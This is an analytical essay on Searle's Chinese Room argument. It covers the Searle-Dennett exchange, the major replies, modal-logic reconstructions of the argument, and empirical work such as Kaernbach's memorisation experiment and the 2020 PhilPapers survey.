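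Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, argued in 1988 that a program's power to make things happen gives it a "toehold in semantics". If a robot's internal symbol for hamburgers appears when a hamburger is in front of the robot, and makes the robot's arm reach out, it's less clear that the symbol could just as well stand for a chess move. Searle had discussed such a robot in 1984, imagining himself inside its skull. When the robot picks up a hamburger, a symbol arrives, and he has no idea what it means or where it came from. But to conclude that the robot doesn't know either, we again need the part-whole premise.

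If the third premise is about uninterpreted symbols on a page, Searle doesn't need to argue for it, but it doesn't apply to a running machine. To apply to one, the premise has to be that no pattern of causes and effects that a program can specify is enough for meaning. This may well be true, but functionalists deny it, it doesn't follow from any definition, and Searle's main evidence for it is the Chinese Room thought experiment itself.

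### "Which of the three premises?"

In November 1995 Searle reviewed several books about consciousness for The New York Review of Books, in two instalments. He set out the three premises again in the first, *The Mystery of Consciousness*. In the second he turned to *Consciousness Explained*, where Dennett had objected that no man could carry out such a program. Searle answered that Einstein had asked people to imagine a rocket travelling at 90 per cent of the speed of light, and that it would miss the point to say nobody could build one. He then asked why Dennett didn't say which of the three premises he rejected.

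Searle guessed that Dennett really objected to the premise that minds have mental contents and didn't want to admit it. People can accept that premise but mean different things by it. Searle means intrinsic contents. In *Can Computers Think?* he describes asking John McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy said it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold and that it was just right. If that is enough for having contents, machines can easily have them, and the third premise is hard to defend.

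Dennett's letter appeared in The New York Review of Books that December. He said he had answered the question eight years earlier in his chapter *Fast Thinking*, where he had quoted the whole argument and shown that all three premises were false "when given the interpretation they need for the argument to go through". He added that this was one of his seven published criticisms of the Chinese Room. He didn't repeat his case against each premise in the letter.

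The letter suggests that Searle's guess was partly right. Dennett says the intuition he thinks is fatally false is the conviction that our conscious states have "intrinsic" content. But he also says that Darwin III, a robot built by the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman's group, has intentionality as real as any on the planet. So he thinks that minds have contents. He rejects the kind of content that Searle says only minds can have, and without that kind the second premise doesn't separate people from machines.

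Searle replied that he had just reread the 1987 chapter and found no serious effort to attack the premises. He complained that Dennett assumed whatever behaves as if it had a mind must have one, which is what the Chinese Room was supposed to challenge. He also mentioned a newer argument, that even a computer's syntax depends on an observer. And he said Dennett had misread him as claiming only that the man doesn't *consciously* understand Chinese. Searle's claim was that the man doesn't understand it even unconsciously, because the syntax of the program isn't sufficient for understanding the semantics of a language. He was now using a general claim about programs to prove that the man doesn't understand Chinese, the reverse of his 1980 argument, which took the man's lack of understanding as quite obvious and drew the claim about programs from it.

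## How the stated conclusion changed, 1980 to 2010

Between 1980 and 2010, Searle said at different times that running a program isn't enough for understanding, for intentionality, for having a mind, and for consciousness. He also argued that it isn't clear what it means to say that something runs a program. These are different claims, and premises that support one may not support another.

| Date | Searle's conclusion | What it needs besides the man's failure to understand Chinese |
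|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Schank's computer understands nothing of any stories | Nothing else in the room understands Chinese, and the computer has nothing relevant that the room lacks |
| 1980 | No program is by itself sufficient for intentionality | The same is true of every program, and of every state that is about something |
| 1984 and 1990 | Programs are neither constitutive of nor sufficient for minds | Minds have contents, and no way of handling symbols by their shape is enough for contents |
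| 1990s | Computation is relative to an observer, so the computational theory of mind lacks a clear sense | No facts about a thing itself settle which program it is running (the man plays no part here) |
| 2010 | Running a program isn't by itself sufficient for consciousness or intentionality | A program that produced consciousness would also produce understanding |

The 1980 article alone contains claims of different strengths. Searle first says that Schank's work leaves the claims of strong AI "totally unsupported", which is compatible with their being true. Soon afterwards he says that the computer understands nothing at all. Language Log's *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding* (2024) criticizes Searle for making too many unexplained assumptions, and a reader replies that the critical point is that the man doesn't understand the Chinese questions *in the same way* as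 the English ones. This weaker claim would leave room for a different kind of understanding, which Searle meant to rule out.

Searle goes further in the paper's abstract, saying that running a program is never by itself a sufficient condition of intentionality. Understanding Chinese is only one example of intentionality. Searle finds it natural to credit dogs with intentional states, and a dog can want its dinner without knowing any language. If a program did for a computer whatever a dog's brain does for a dog, the man could run it without understanding Chinese, but that wouldn't show that the program fails to produce intentionality, since dogs don't understand Chinese either. Searle would need a new thought experiment in which the man runs the dog program without acquiring a dog's desires. That result seems likely, but he would again need the part-whole premise to rule out the possibility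 that something other than the man has those desires.

Searle was more cautious about whether programs explain how people understand. In 1980 he wrote that his example suggested, "though certainly not demonstrated", that the program is irrelevant to his understanding of English. In 1990 he concluded only that brains can't produce minds solely by running a program. Someone who thinks understanding requires a program and a body, or a program and the right chemistry, can accept that conclusion.

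### What Searle says he hasn't proved

In *Scientific American*, Searle says he is refuting only strong AI, the thesis that computers with the right programs *must* be thinking because running such a program is all there is to thinking. He says he isn't refuting the thesis that, for all we know, they *might* be thinking. As in 1980, he doesn't deny that computers can think.

In 1980, Searle called stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes "the wrong kind of stuff to have intentionality". (Joseph Weizenbaum had shown how to build a computer from a roll of toilet paper and some small stones.) Searle was clearer in 1990, when he wrote that whether non-biological systems can think is "up for grabs". Whatever such a system is made of, it would need causal powers at least equivalent to the brain's, just as an electric engine needs at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast.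 He calls this conclusion trivial, and it is, since anything that can produce a mind has the power to produce one. It doesn't show which materials have that power, and the Chinese Room can't show this either, because it is about programs.

Rejecting strong AI doesn't commit anyone to the view that computers only simulate thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes weak AI as the view that computers "just simulate thought" and that their apparent understanding isn't real. Searle defines it only as the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. A person could accept weak AI in Searle's sense, reject strong AI, and still believe that some future computer will understand Chinese because of something about its hardware.

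### Dennett's two propositions

Dennett thought that many people agreed with Searle because they had mistaken his conclusion for a different one. In his 1987 chapter on fast thinking, Dennett sets out two propositions, which he labels S and D after their defenders. In paraphrase:

- **(S)** No computer program by itself could be enough to produce mental phenomena with intentional content, which human brains can produce.
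- **(D)** Nobody could program an electronic digital computer to control the swift, intelligent activity of a normal human being, which human brains can control.

According to both propositions, the brain has a power that computers lack, but (S) is about having a mind and (D) is about what a machine can do. If a robot controlled by an ordinary computer could run a household as well as a person, including cooking dinner and discussing repairs with the plumber, it would be strong evidence against (D). It would be no evidence against (S), since Searle could say that the robot did all this without understanding anything.

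Neither proposition implies the other. (D) might be true just because electronic machines are too slow, as Dennett's argument from speed suggests. Dennett wasn't convinced that (D) was true, but he thought it would be foolish to bet against it. He could accept (D) and still defend strong AI, because the right program would produce a mind on anything that could run it fast enough. Searle confirmed in a letter to Dennett that he wasn't claiming (D).

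Dennett's suspicion about readers rests only on his impression that many of Searle's supporters were much surer of the conclusion than of the steps leading to it, and that some badly wanted it to be true. But the mistake is easy to make, and critics can make it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Thagard wrote in 2013 that self-driving cars had refuted the Chinese Room Argument. A car that can find its way through traffic seems to count against claims like (D), but Searle would say that it drives without knowing what a road is.

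### Every program, or some program

Searle's remark about "must" and "might" also bears on a distinction that Herbert Simon and Eisenstadt drew in 2002. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, *logical strong AI* is the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands, and *empirical strong AI* is the thesis that it is possible to program a computer that convincingly satisfies the ordinary criteria of understanding. Simon and Eisenstadt grant that Searle refutes logical strong AI but say that his argument does not affect empirical strong AI.

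If one person who can't drive passes the driving test by luck, it's false that everybody who passes can drive, but that is no evidence that driving can't be taught. In the same way, if the room passes the Turing test and nothing in it understands Chinese, logical strong AI is false. A single exception is enough to refute it, so Searle doesn't need the generality premise here.

But many of Searle's opponents never believed logical strong AI. The philosopher Georges Rey, for example, says that his version of the computational theory doesn't imply that every system that passes the Turing test thinks, since it matters how the system gets its answers. In most of the dispute, strong AI is the claim that *some* program guarantees understanding, and Searle does need the generality premise to refute that.

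It is harder to say what the room implies about empirical strong AI, because that depends on the criteria. If they concern only what a system says and does, Searle accepted the thesis from the start, since he stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If satisfying them means really understanding, Simon and Eisenstadt have to show that some machines understand. They discuss three actual programs and argue that computers learn what words mean by associating them with things "as detected through sensory stimuli". They even think it's easier to establish that a machine understands than that a person does, because we can see exactly how the machine works.

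If a computer's understanding depends partly on its sensors, it doesn't understand *merely* by running a program. So even if Simon and Eisenstadt are right about their machines, Searle's conclusion about programs could still be true.

### Putting the room inside a robot

Searle had heard a version of this proposal at Yale before he published. According to the *Robot Reply*, Schank's computer doesn't understand stories because it has no contact with the things they are about. If the computer were inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, it could connect its symbols with real hamburgers, and then it would understand.

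Searle answers by putting the man inside the robot, a reply he repeated in 1984. The man doesn't know that some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the robot's camera, or that some of those he hands out drive the motors in its arms and legs. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and simply moves as a result of its wiring and program.

He also says that the Robot Reply "tacitly concedes" that thinking isn't just handling symbols, since it adds causal relations with the outside world. That is fair if strong AI is a claim about the program alone. But later in the same article he describes strong AI as the view that a program *with the right input and output* is sufficient for intentionality, and he includes inputs and outputs again in 1990. If the right input is light from a hamburger and the right output is a hand closing around it, people who make the Robot Reply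 are defending strong AI as he defined it. Searle could say that "input" means only the symbols that reach the program. On that reading, the camera gives the man more symbols to process but brings him no closer to understanding them.

In a comment published alongside the 1980 article and quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jerry Fodor said Searle was certainly right that running the same program as a brain isn't in itself sufficient for having beliefs. But he thought a computer could have beliefs about the world if its states had the right causal links to things in the world. He said that nobody knows what the right links are, but that they don't pass through a man sitting in a robot's head. He accused Searle of concluding that no links would work just because these don't.

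Fodor is right about the inference, since a call that fails because someone cut the cable doesn't show that telephones don't work. But it isn't obvious that the man is like a cut cable, since he passes on every signal correctly. A postal worker who can't read Welsh can still get a letter to the right house in Cardiff by matching the postcode. So Fodor needed to explain why having a man in the chain spoils the link. In 1991 he gave up his earlier version of the Robot Reply and argued instead that the man wasn't running the program.

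Another possible reply was that the man inside the robot doesn't prevent its symbols from being about things. Around 1980, many philosophers were coming to believe that what a word or thought is about depends partly on its connections with the world, whether or not anybody is aware of them. Hilary Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain that had spent its whole life in a vat, fed a simulated world, couldn't wonder whether it was a brain in a vat, because its word "vat" would have no connection with vats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Alan Turing, which is of Turing even if everybody who sees it takes him for someone else. If a robot's symbols can be about things in the same way, it doesn't matter that the man inside doesn't know about its camera.

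Searle resisted this view of meaning. He would say, correctly, that the photograph understands nothing. For him the symbols have to mean something *to* somebody, which is a different kind of meaning from the photograph's being about Turing.

Several philosophers thus agree with Searle that a program alone isn't enough for understanding, but still expect that a computer could understand if it were connected to the world in the right way. Tim Crane, another of them, says that meaning "might begin to get a foothold" if the outside world had some impact on the room, and adds that this concedes that thinking can't be simply symbol manipulation. If Searle claims only that a program alone doesn't produce understanding, these critics agree with him.

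### Whether anything is a computer by itself

In the 1990s Searle argued that nothing in a program even counts as a symbol unless an observer treats it as one. He had come close to saying this in 1980, when he wrote that the information in the Chinese symbols is solely in the eyes of the programmers and interpreters, and that "everything is a digital computer".

The later argument runs roughly as follows:

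1. Physics tells us what the voltage in a circuit is, but not that it counts as a 1. People decide that.
2. So whether something is computing depends on how people interpret it.
3. Whether somebody is in pain, or understands English, doesn't depend on how anyone interprets her.
4. So we can't explain minds by saying that they are computations.

Searle thought that you can assign a computational interpretation to anything. He said that some pattern of molecule movements in a wall has the same structure as WordStar, an early word-processing program. On his view, the theory that the mind is a computer program is worse than false, because it has no clear sense. He called the point obvious and said, "I should have seen it ten years ago, but I did not."

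If Searle was right, he hardly needed the Chinese Room. If a wall runs every program, it also runs whichever program is supposed to produce understanding of Chinese, so strong AI implies that the wall understands Chinese. But the new argument also creates a problem for the old one, which starts from a man running a program. If no fact settles which program the man is running, it isn't a fact that he runs the program without understanding Chinese. Searle can reply that in 1980 he was accepting his opponents' idea of a program for the sake of argument. That seems reasonable, but he then has two separate objections to strong AI, that it is false and that its meaning is unclear.

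David Chalmers, Ned Block and John Haugeland all replied that walls aren't computers. If you film the molecules in a wall for one second, then label one arrangement "somebody types A" and a later one "A appears on the screen", you have matched the wall to something WordStar might have done. But if somebody had typed B on a machine that really runs WordStar, B would have appeared, whereas the wall's molecules would have kept jostling whatever anyone typed. Running a program depends on what *would* happen with other inputs, and an observer doesn't decide that.

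Georges Rey adds that a property can be missing from physics without depending on observers. Physics textbooks don't define "predator", but foxes ate rabbits before anybody was there to describe it. The critics seem to me to need only the point that choosing which voltages to call 1 is like choosing the length of a mile, which doesn't change how far away Chicago is.

### What we attribute to other people

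Searle insisted that there is a fact about whether something understands, whatever observers say. Another objection from Yale, the *Other Minds Reply*, concerns how anyone could find out. You judge that other people understand Chinese by how they behave. If a computer behaves just as well, it seems you should judge that it understands Chinese too.

Searle replies that the question is what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. Counterfeit money illustrates the difference. We judge whether a banknote is real by its look and feel, but it is real because of where it came from, so a perfect forgery is still a forgery. Likewise, a person's good answers may be our evidence that she understands Chinese without being what her understanding consists in.

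This answer is good as far as it goes, but it is harder to say what the room lacks than what a forged note lacks, and the police can sometimes trace a forged note to the wrong printing press. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Searle's reply may be too short, and discusses philosophical zombies, which have no experiences. If understanding English requires certain experiences, a zombie doesn't understand it, though nobody could tell by talking to it. Natural selection couldn't have favoured people who really understood each other over zombies, since a zombie would run just as fast when warned of a tiger.

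Searle had reasons for trusting that other people aren't like this. In 1980 he said that we credit dogs and apes with mental states partly because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and partly because we can see that they are made of similar stuff to us, with recognisable eyes and noses. Similar causes probably have similar effects.

Dennett described a case where that reasoning no longer applies. Searle had invited readers to imagine discovering that their own heads contained silicon chips instead of neurons, which he said was logically possible. If that happened to you, Dennett writes, you would know that silicon can produce intentionality, because you would have it, but nobody else would learn this from looking inside your head. And if you found chips in somebody else's head, her normal behaviour would give you no reason, on Searle's view, to think that she had a mind. What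 Searle attributes to other people therefore sounds a lot like consciousness, because each person can confirm it directly only in her own case.

### Understanding and consciousness

In 1987, Dennett wrote that the crux for Searle was "consciousness, not 'semantics.'" Searle had written, in a paper Dennett saw before publication, that a robot that got on perfectly well in the world "might be a total zombie". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers says in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that Searle first aimed his argument at machine intentionality, but that Searle's later writings show the real issue is consciousness, which he considers necessary for intentionality. Terry Horgan endorsed this connection in 2013. For him, the real moral of the Chinese Room is that genuine intentionality requires states with "intrinsic phenomenal character", meaning there is something it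 is like to have them.

In 2010 Searle wrote that he had "demonstrated years ago" that running a program isn't by itself sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality", and cited the 1980 article. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the original argument doesn't directly support this claim. It points out that a program might produce understanding without consciousness, and that a sophisticated robot might be about as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

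Even if understanding requires consciousness, the link that Searle, Chalmers and Horgan describe, a program that produces no understanding of Chinese might still produce consciousness of some other kind, just as a room without fire can still contain oxygen. To rule that out, Searle needs the reverse claim, that a program that produced consciousness would also produce understanding. This is fairly plausible for a program that holds conversations in Chinese, since if running it created a conscious being, that being would presumably know what it was saying. It is much less plausible for a program modelled on a dog.

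The link between understanding and consciousness does support the conclusion if the argument starts from consciousness. If running a program never produces consciousness, and understanding requires consciousness, then running a program never produces understanding. But the Chinese Room is a poor way to show that a program produces no consciousness, because the room contains a conscious man. He can report only that following the rules gives *him* no new experience of understanding Chinese. As Searle put it in 1980, the program "carries no additional intentionality" when you give it to a man who already has some. If running the program gave somebody else experiences, the man wouldn't know about them.

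Chalmers takes that possibility as seriously as Maudlin did, and compares the man to a demon who merely keeps the causal process going. He also imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with digital circuits that do the same job. Her behavior would stay the same throughout, and he finds it implausible that she would lose her experiences along the way. Zenon Pylyshyn had used a similar case in 1980 to argue that, on Searle's view, you would go on talking exactly as you do now but at some point stop meaning anything by it.

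Searle nevertheless has a good case that he had one thing in mind throughout. In his 1980 article, he mentioned "consciousness, intentionality, and all the rest of it" when discussing artificial brains, and said that pain and love are neither harder nor easier for a computer than thinking is. In a note on intentionality, he referred readers to a 1979 paper in which he had already said he believed that only beings capable of conscious states could have intentional ones. He opened the 1990 article by asking whether a machine can have conscious thoughts. His reason also hardly changed. In 1980 he wrote that you can always run the same program on something that lacks the causal powers of the original machine. In 2010 he wrote that when we say two systems run the same program, we leave out their physical makeup, and with it the specific biological powers by which brains produce thought.

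Even if Searle believed all along that intentional states require consciousness, he hadn't argued for it. In 1979 he admitted that he didn't know how to demonstrate it, and he didn't list it as a premise in 1980, 1984 or 1990. On his view, an intentional state must at least be *potentially* conscious, as your knowledge of your own phone number is while you're thinking about lunch. If the man understood Chinese, even unconsciously, he should then be able to bring the meaning of some symbol to mind, and he can't, however hard he tries. This would give Searle a principled defence of something close to the introspection premise, but it wouldn't persuade Hauser or Dennett, who think that a person or a machine can grasp a meaning without ever being able to become aware of it.

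## Logical reconstructions and surveys of intuition, since 2005

Searle still called the Chinese Room a demonstration in 2010. If it is one, other people should be able to write it out and check it. Several philosophers have tried, mostly with modal logic. A few researchers have instead collected data, by having people act out part of the story or by asking philosophers for their verdict on it.

### One possible case

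Logicians write □ for "necessarily" and ◇ for "possibly". If C is the program that supposedly produces understanding, strong AI is the claim

□ (whatever runs C understands Chinese).

The box makes this a bold claim. It covers every computer that anybody could build, as well as men with rule books and networks of water pipes. Bold claims are easy to refute, and this one is false if

◇ (something runs C and doesn't understand Chinese).

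The counterexample only has to be possible. If an engineer says that no lorry under ten tonnes could bring down her bridge, a sound calculation showing that a nine-tonne lorry could do so refutes her, even if nobody has ever built such a lorry. Likewise, it doesn't matter to Searle's argument that a real man would need thousands of years to run C.

But the engineer's critic has a calculation, while Searle has a story that he asks us to imagine. To get from the story to the second formula, he needs a further step, that what we can imagine in this way is possible. This step is much more respectable than the imagination premise, that what we can't imagine isn't so. Philosophers rely on this step all the time, and so does anyone who decides that a sofa could go against another wall by picturing it there.

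### Finding no contradiction, and filling in the picture

David Chalmers distinguished two kinds of imagining in a 2002 paper on whether conceivability entails possibility. A claim is *negatively* conceivable if we can't find a contradiction in it. It is *positively* conceivable if we can imagine a situation in which it is true and fill in the details coherently. Stephen Yablo had argued in 1993 that only something like the second kind is a guide to what is possible.

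An example from arithmetic shows why the first kind is weak evidence. In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne claimed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, and nobody proved him wrong until Édouard Lucas did in 1876. Arithmetic is the same in every possible situation, so the number could never have been prime, even though nobody before Lucas had found a contradiction in the idea. People could imagine Mersenne's colleagues congratulating him on his prime, but they were imagining only the congratulations, not the number being prime.

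The claim that a man runs C and nothing in the room understands Chinese contains no obvious contradiction. But strong AI contains no obvious contradiction either, or at least Searle, who says it does, never derived one. If finding no contradiction were enough to show that a claim is possible, both claims would be possible. Strong AI is a claim about necessity, and in S5, the system of modal logic that philosophers usually use for this sort of necessity, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, because necessity already covers every possible case. So if strong AI were possibly true, it would be true, and we could use the same test to both prove and refute it.

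Searle therefore needs the more demanding kind of imagining, which is possible in the man's case. You can picture the shelves, the ledger and the unfamiliar characters, and you can imagine the man's bewilderment in as much detail as you like, since most people have looked at writing they couldn't read.

Then try adding that nothing *else* in the room understands Chinese. It's hard to say what you would put in the picture. The man, the paper and the answers look exactly as they would if running the program did create somebody who understood. The lack of understanding is more like a caption under the picture, and anyone can write a caption. (Critics who say that there is a second mind in the room are no better off, since they are writing a caption too.)

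Damper thinks Searle's scenario is too sketchy. He borrows an idea from Roy Sorensen, whose 1992 book on thought experiments catalogues the ways they go wrong. One is *undersupposing*, in which the inventor of the story leaves out so much that listeners supply different details and end up arguing about different stories. Damper says Searle left out all the details. Searle doesn't explain how the program stores its knowledge of the world, or how it would cope if somebody asked what the question before last had been. He couldn't explain it because he didn't know how to write such a program, and Damper added in 2004 that nobody else knew either.

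John Preston, who co-edited a 2002 collection on the Chinese Room, had dismissed complaints that the thought experiment is unrealistic, comparing it with Einstein's request that we imagine riding on the front of a beam of light. Damper answers that physicists can use a well-tested theory to work out what would follow in a strange situation, while philosophers of mind have no such theory. He adds that we can no more know what it would be like to be the man who has memorised the program than what it is like to be a bat.

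That seems right about the man's experience as a whole, but Searle needs only one fact about it. However the program works, a more detailed description would give the man more rules to follow, not a translation. The missing details matter much more to the question of what the whole system does.

### Damper's five lines

In 2006 Damper fitted the argument into a pattern that Sorensen had proposed for thought experiments that aim to refute a theory. Mulder and Muller (2023), in *Modal-Logical Reconstructions of Thought Experiments*, set out the pattern in symbols. Put into words and slightly expanded, it comes to this:

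1. Strong AI is true.
2. If strong AI is true, then necessarily anything that runs the Chinese program understands Chinese.
3. If that were so and Searle ran the program by hand, Searle would understand Chinese.
4. It isn't possible that Searle understands Chinese.
5. It is possible that Searle runs the program by hand and answers like a native speaker.

Sorensen held that the five lines can't all be true, so anyone who accepts four must reject the fifth. Searle rejects line 1. His critics each reject one of the others, and the pattern is mainly useful for classifying them. Someone who thinks understanding takes both a program and a body can reject line 2. Supporters of the Systems Reply reject line 3 because they say the system runs the program and Searle does only part of the work. Those who suspect the man would understand Chinese without noticing reject line 4, and those who think no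 human could do the job reject line 5.

Line 4 is oddly strong, since Searle could have taken lessons and understood Chinese. He needs only the weaker claim that he *wouldn't* understand it in the situation he describes. A simpler pattern by Sören Häggqvist, which Mulder and Muller also discuss, requires only this weaker claim. In this pattern, strong AI implies that Searle would understand Chinese if he ran the program. He could run it, but he wouldn't understand Chinese if he did, so strong AI is false.

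Mulder and Muller show that neither pattern is quite valid. The problem is sentences like line 3, which say what would happen if something else did. On David Lewis's standard account, "if I had dropped the glass, it would have broken" is true if the glass breaks in the situations most like the real one in which I drop it. If no situation in which I drop it is similar enough to the real one to count, the sentence is automatically true, whatever follows the "if" clause. A man who runs C may be possible but too remote from reality to count. Line 3 would then be true automatically, and nothing would follow about what Searle could understand.

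Mulder and Muller add a premise to close the gap in Sorensen's pattern. The premise is roughly that if A is possible, and B would be true if A were true, then B is also possible. They can't imagine anybody rejecting this, but they remark that "promoting our lack of imagination to a philosophical impossibility sends shivers down our spine".

The gap is harmless in the Chinese Room argument. If Searle is the thing that runs the program, line 3 follows from the claim that *anything* that runs the program understands, however remote the situation. If he isn't, line 3 is false, as defenders of the Systems Reply argue. It makes no difference in either case how far the man is from any real person. The argument is valid once it is written out properly, but the old disagreement about who or what runs the program remains.

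The word "possible" in line 5 could also mean logically, physically or practically possible, three senses that Damper mentions. Running C is certainly impractical for a man, and running it at the speed of conversation is probably physically impossible. Sorensen thinks that calling a thought experiment far-fetched is not a good objection, and that a critic has to show it is impossible in the relevant sense. The relevant sense depends on what strong AI claims. If running the right program is all there is to understanding, as Searle puts it, then the mere logical possibility of running the program without understanding is enough to refute strong AI.

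But someone could hold instead that programs produce understanding by a law of nature. We can describe a rocket that outruns light without contradicting ourselves, but that doesn't refute the law that nothing outruns light. Nor does an imaginary room refute a claim about the laws of our world. Chalmers holds a similar view about consciousness, that the right functional organisation gives rise to it by natural law but not by logical necessity.

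### Shaffer's hole and Nute's answer

Shaffer (2009), in *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, divides Searle's argument into nine steps. The first six retell the story, beginning with the room's occupant knowing no Chinese. Step 7 is the claim that if these six steps could all be true together, syntax isn't sufficient for mental content. Step 8 is the claim that they could all be true together, and step 9 is the conclusion that syntax isn't sufficient.

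Step 7 is a broad claim, so Shaffer tries a narrower one, that the *occupant of the room* lacks the mental states of a native speaker. This is much easier to accept, but it doesn't cover programs in general. To reach Searle's conclusion from it, Shaffer has to add a premise he calls SM: if the occupant doesn't have a native speaker's mental states, then syntax isn't sufficient for mental content. SM combines the part-whole premise with the generality premise, since it goes from the man to everything in the room and from this room to syntax in general. Shaffer says that Searle offers no substantive argument for SM.

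Shaffer also criticizes the usual replies. In one version of the Systems Reply, the occupant understands Chinese, and in another, the room does. Shaffer thinks defenders of both versions simply assert that a system with the right formal structure must understand, which is what Searle denies. He thinks functionalists should make the weaker claim that syntax *could* be sufficient for semantics.

To show this, Shaffer describes a possible world, w₁, where a law of nature makes meaning emerge from any sufficiently rich system of syntax. The world is otherwise just like ours, and Shaffer adds that it may be ours. In w₁, the man could run his program and understand nothing because the program isn't rich enough, but he would understand if he ran a richer one. So his failure to understand doesn't show that syntax is never enough, and SM is false in w₁. Shaffer sees no contradiction in such a law,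 and notes that we already accept emergent properties such as liquidity.

This damages SM, but it helps strong AI less than it seems to. If meaning emerges in w₁ because of an extra law, then the same program could run in a world without that law and produce no meaning. Strong AI requires the program to be enough for understanding in every world, not just in w₁. Searle could even accept that w₁ is possible, since he granted in 1990 that a machine giving off consciousness is a logical possibility.

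Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replied that Shaffer had misinterpreted the modal scope of a major premise, and that Searle's argument doesn't contain the error. The scope of a modal word like "must" is the part of the sentence it governs. For example, "If Ann is a widow, she must have been married" is true if it means that being a widow guarantees having been married, but false if it means that Ann, being a widow, never had the option of staying single.

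"Sufficient" also has two readings. If a program is sufficient for understanding whenever it produces understanding in the world where it is running, then w₁ is a good counterexample to SM. The other reading requires the program to produce understanding in every possible world, which makes w₁ irrelevant and allows step 7 to be made almost trivial. If C could run without anything understanding Chinese, then C isn't sufficient for understanding Chinese. Strong AI makes the second, stronger claim, which favours Nute's side of the exchange.

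But the safe version of step 7 requires a scenario in which *nothing* understands Chinese, and Shaffer's first step is only that the occupant doesn't. To strengthen the first step, Searle has to bring back the part-whole premise.

### Who has to prove what

Searle's critics use thought experiments too. Copeland imagines researchers who take over part of somebody's brain, Cole imagines conscious neurons, and Shaffer imagines an extra law of nature. Damper thinks Copeland's thought experiment is no better than Searle's.

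Whether it matters depends on what the critic wants to establish, because "might" has two meanings. If you say your keys might be in the car, you mean that nothing you know rules it out, but you can say your blue car might have been red while knowing that it isn't. Copeland needs only the first meaning to show that Searle has no proof. Damper doubts that this differs much from the Systems Reply, since one can also read that reply as saying only that understanding *could* reside in the system. On that reading, the Systems Reply neither begs the question nor supports strong AI.

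A critic who says that strong AI is true has to defend the formula with the box in front of it, which is a claim of necessity, and describing one system that happens to understand doesn't do that. Searle says that strong AI is false, so he has to show that C really could run with no understanding anywhere, in the second sense of "might". It isn't enough that nobody has ruled this out.

Damper supposes Searle might answer that AI researchers should supply the missing details of the program, since they say that machines understand. That reply is partly fair, because if they won't say what C is, they can hardly complain that Searle has described it badly. But Searle would still be reporting what would happen if somebody ran a program that neither side can describe.

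### Four assumptions about intuition

In *AI prediction case study 3*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2013) examine whether Searle's 1980 article contains any predictions about AI. They say that its argument depends on strong appeals to intuition, and list four assumptions that it requires. Each roughly matches a premise that other critics found.

| What Armstrong and colleagues say the argument assumes | Closest premise elsewhere in the dispute |
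|---|---|
| The room preserves the relevant properties of the AI's program | The generality premise |
| Intuitive reasoning about the room is therefore relevant to algorithms | The generality premise again, now extended from the room to programs as such |
| The intuition that the room handles only syntax, with no understanding, is correct | The part-whole premise, or the imagination premise if the intuition has no other support |
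| The intuition that human beings do have semantics is correct | Searle's premise that minds have mental contents |

The introspection premise isn't on the list. The paper assumes that the man doesn't understand Chinese, which is probably its safest assumption. Its more interesting contribution is to put the last two assumptions side by side. Searle relies on one intuition about rooms and another about people, and somebody could reject either. One of its three authors suggests that humans may be purely syntactic too, with mental symbols that match real things because evolution favoured creatures whose symbols did.

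They also tried to derive a prediction from the argument. Suppose two teams race to build a machine that passes the Turing test, one with ordinary programming and the other with brain-like components. If only the second machine can understand, and if it's harder to fake understanding than to have it, the second team should usually win. But Searle never assumed that faking is harder. He allowed the room to answer as well as anyone, so his argument gives no reason to expect one team to beat the other.

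### A memorised rule table

In 2005 the psychologist Christian Kaernbach tested the virtual-mind theory by having people run a program from memory on a small scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the results were negative.

Kaernbach used a finite field, a small, closed system of arithmetic. In one such field, the numbers run from 0 to 4 and then start again from 0, so 3 + 4 = 2. If the numbers are written as the letters A to E, this sum becomes "D and E give C", and a table of such rules needn't look like arithmetic. Participants first worked from a table of letters and then memorised it. They learned to give the right answers, but those who hadn't been told what the letters stood for reported no knowledge of their meaning.

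Up to this point, Kaernbach's experiment follows Searle's memorising story, but with real people and a much shorter rule book. To look for understanding that the participants couldn't report, Kaernbach compared the pattern of their reaction times with that of a control group who knew about the numbers. The two patterns were quite similar, but he could explain this by how much people had to hold in memory and by the way one response prepared them for the next. He found no trace of hidden understanding.

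The first result is some evidence for Searle's claim about the man, since it shows that people can follow memorised rules correctly without knowing what the symbols mean. The second result bears much less on virtual minds. Supporters of that reply are talking about conversational programs, and nobody expects a table of sums to create a mind. Reaction times also reflect only what affects the participant's own performance. If a separate mind understood the symbols while the participant kept following the rules, there is no reason to expect the participant to answer faster or slower.

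### What philosophers say about the room

The largest body of evidence on the intuition comes from *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, in which Bourget and Chalmers collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking professional philosophers on 100 questions. One question, listed in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, was "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?" According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), about 67% chose "doesn't understand" and 18% chose "understands".

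These are shares of only the people who answered that question, which not everyone did. Daily Nous' *2020 PhilPapers Survey Begins* (2020) explains that respondents first received 50 questions, the 30 from the 2009 survey and 20 of the new ones, and could then go on to the other 50.

Respondents were asked about the room, not Searle's argument, so the majority of nearly four to one doesn't measure support for the argument. The Churchlands and Sprevak agree with Searle that the room doesn't understand, but they reject his argument. Cole could consistently say the same about the room, because on his view any understanding would belong to somebody else. All of them could choose "doesn't understand" without accepting that programs are never enough for understanding.

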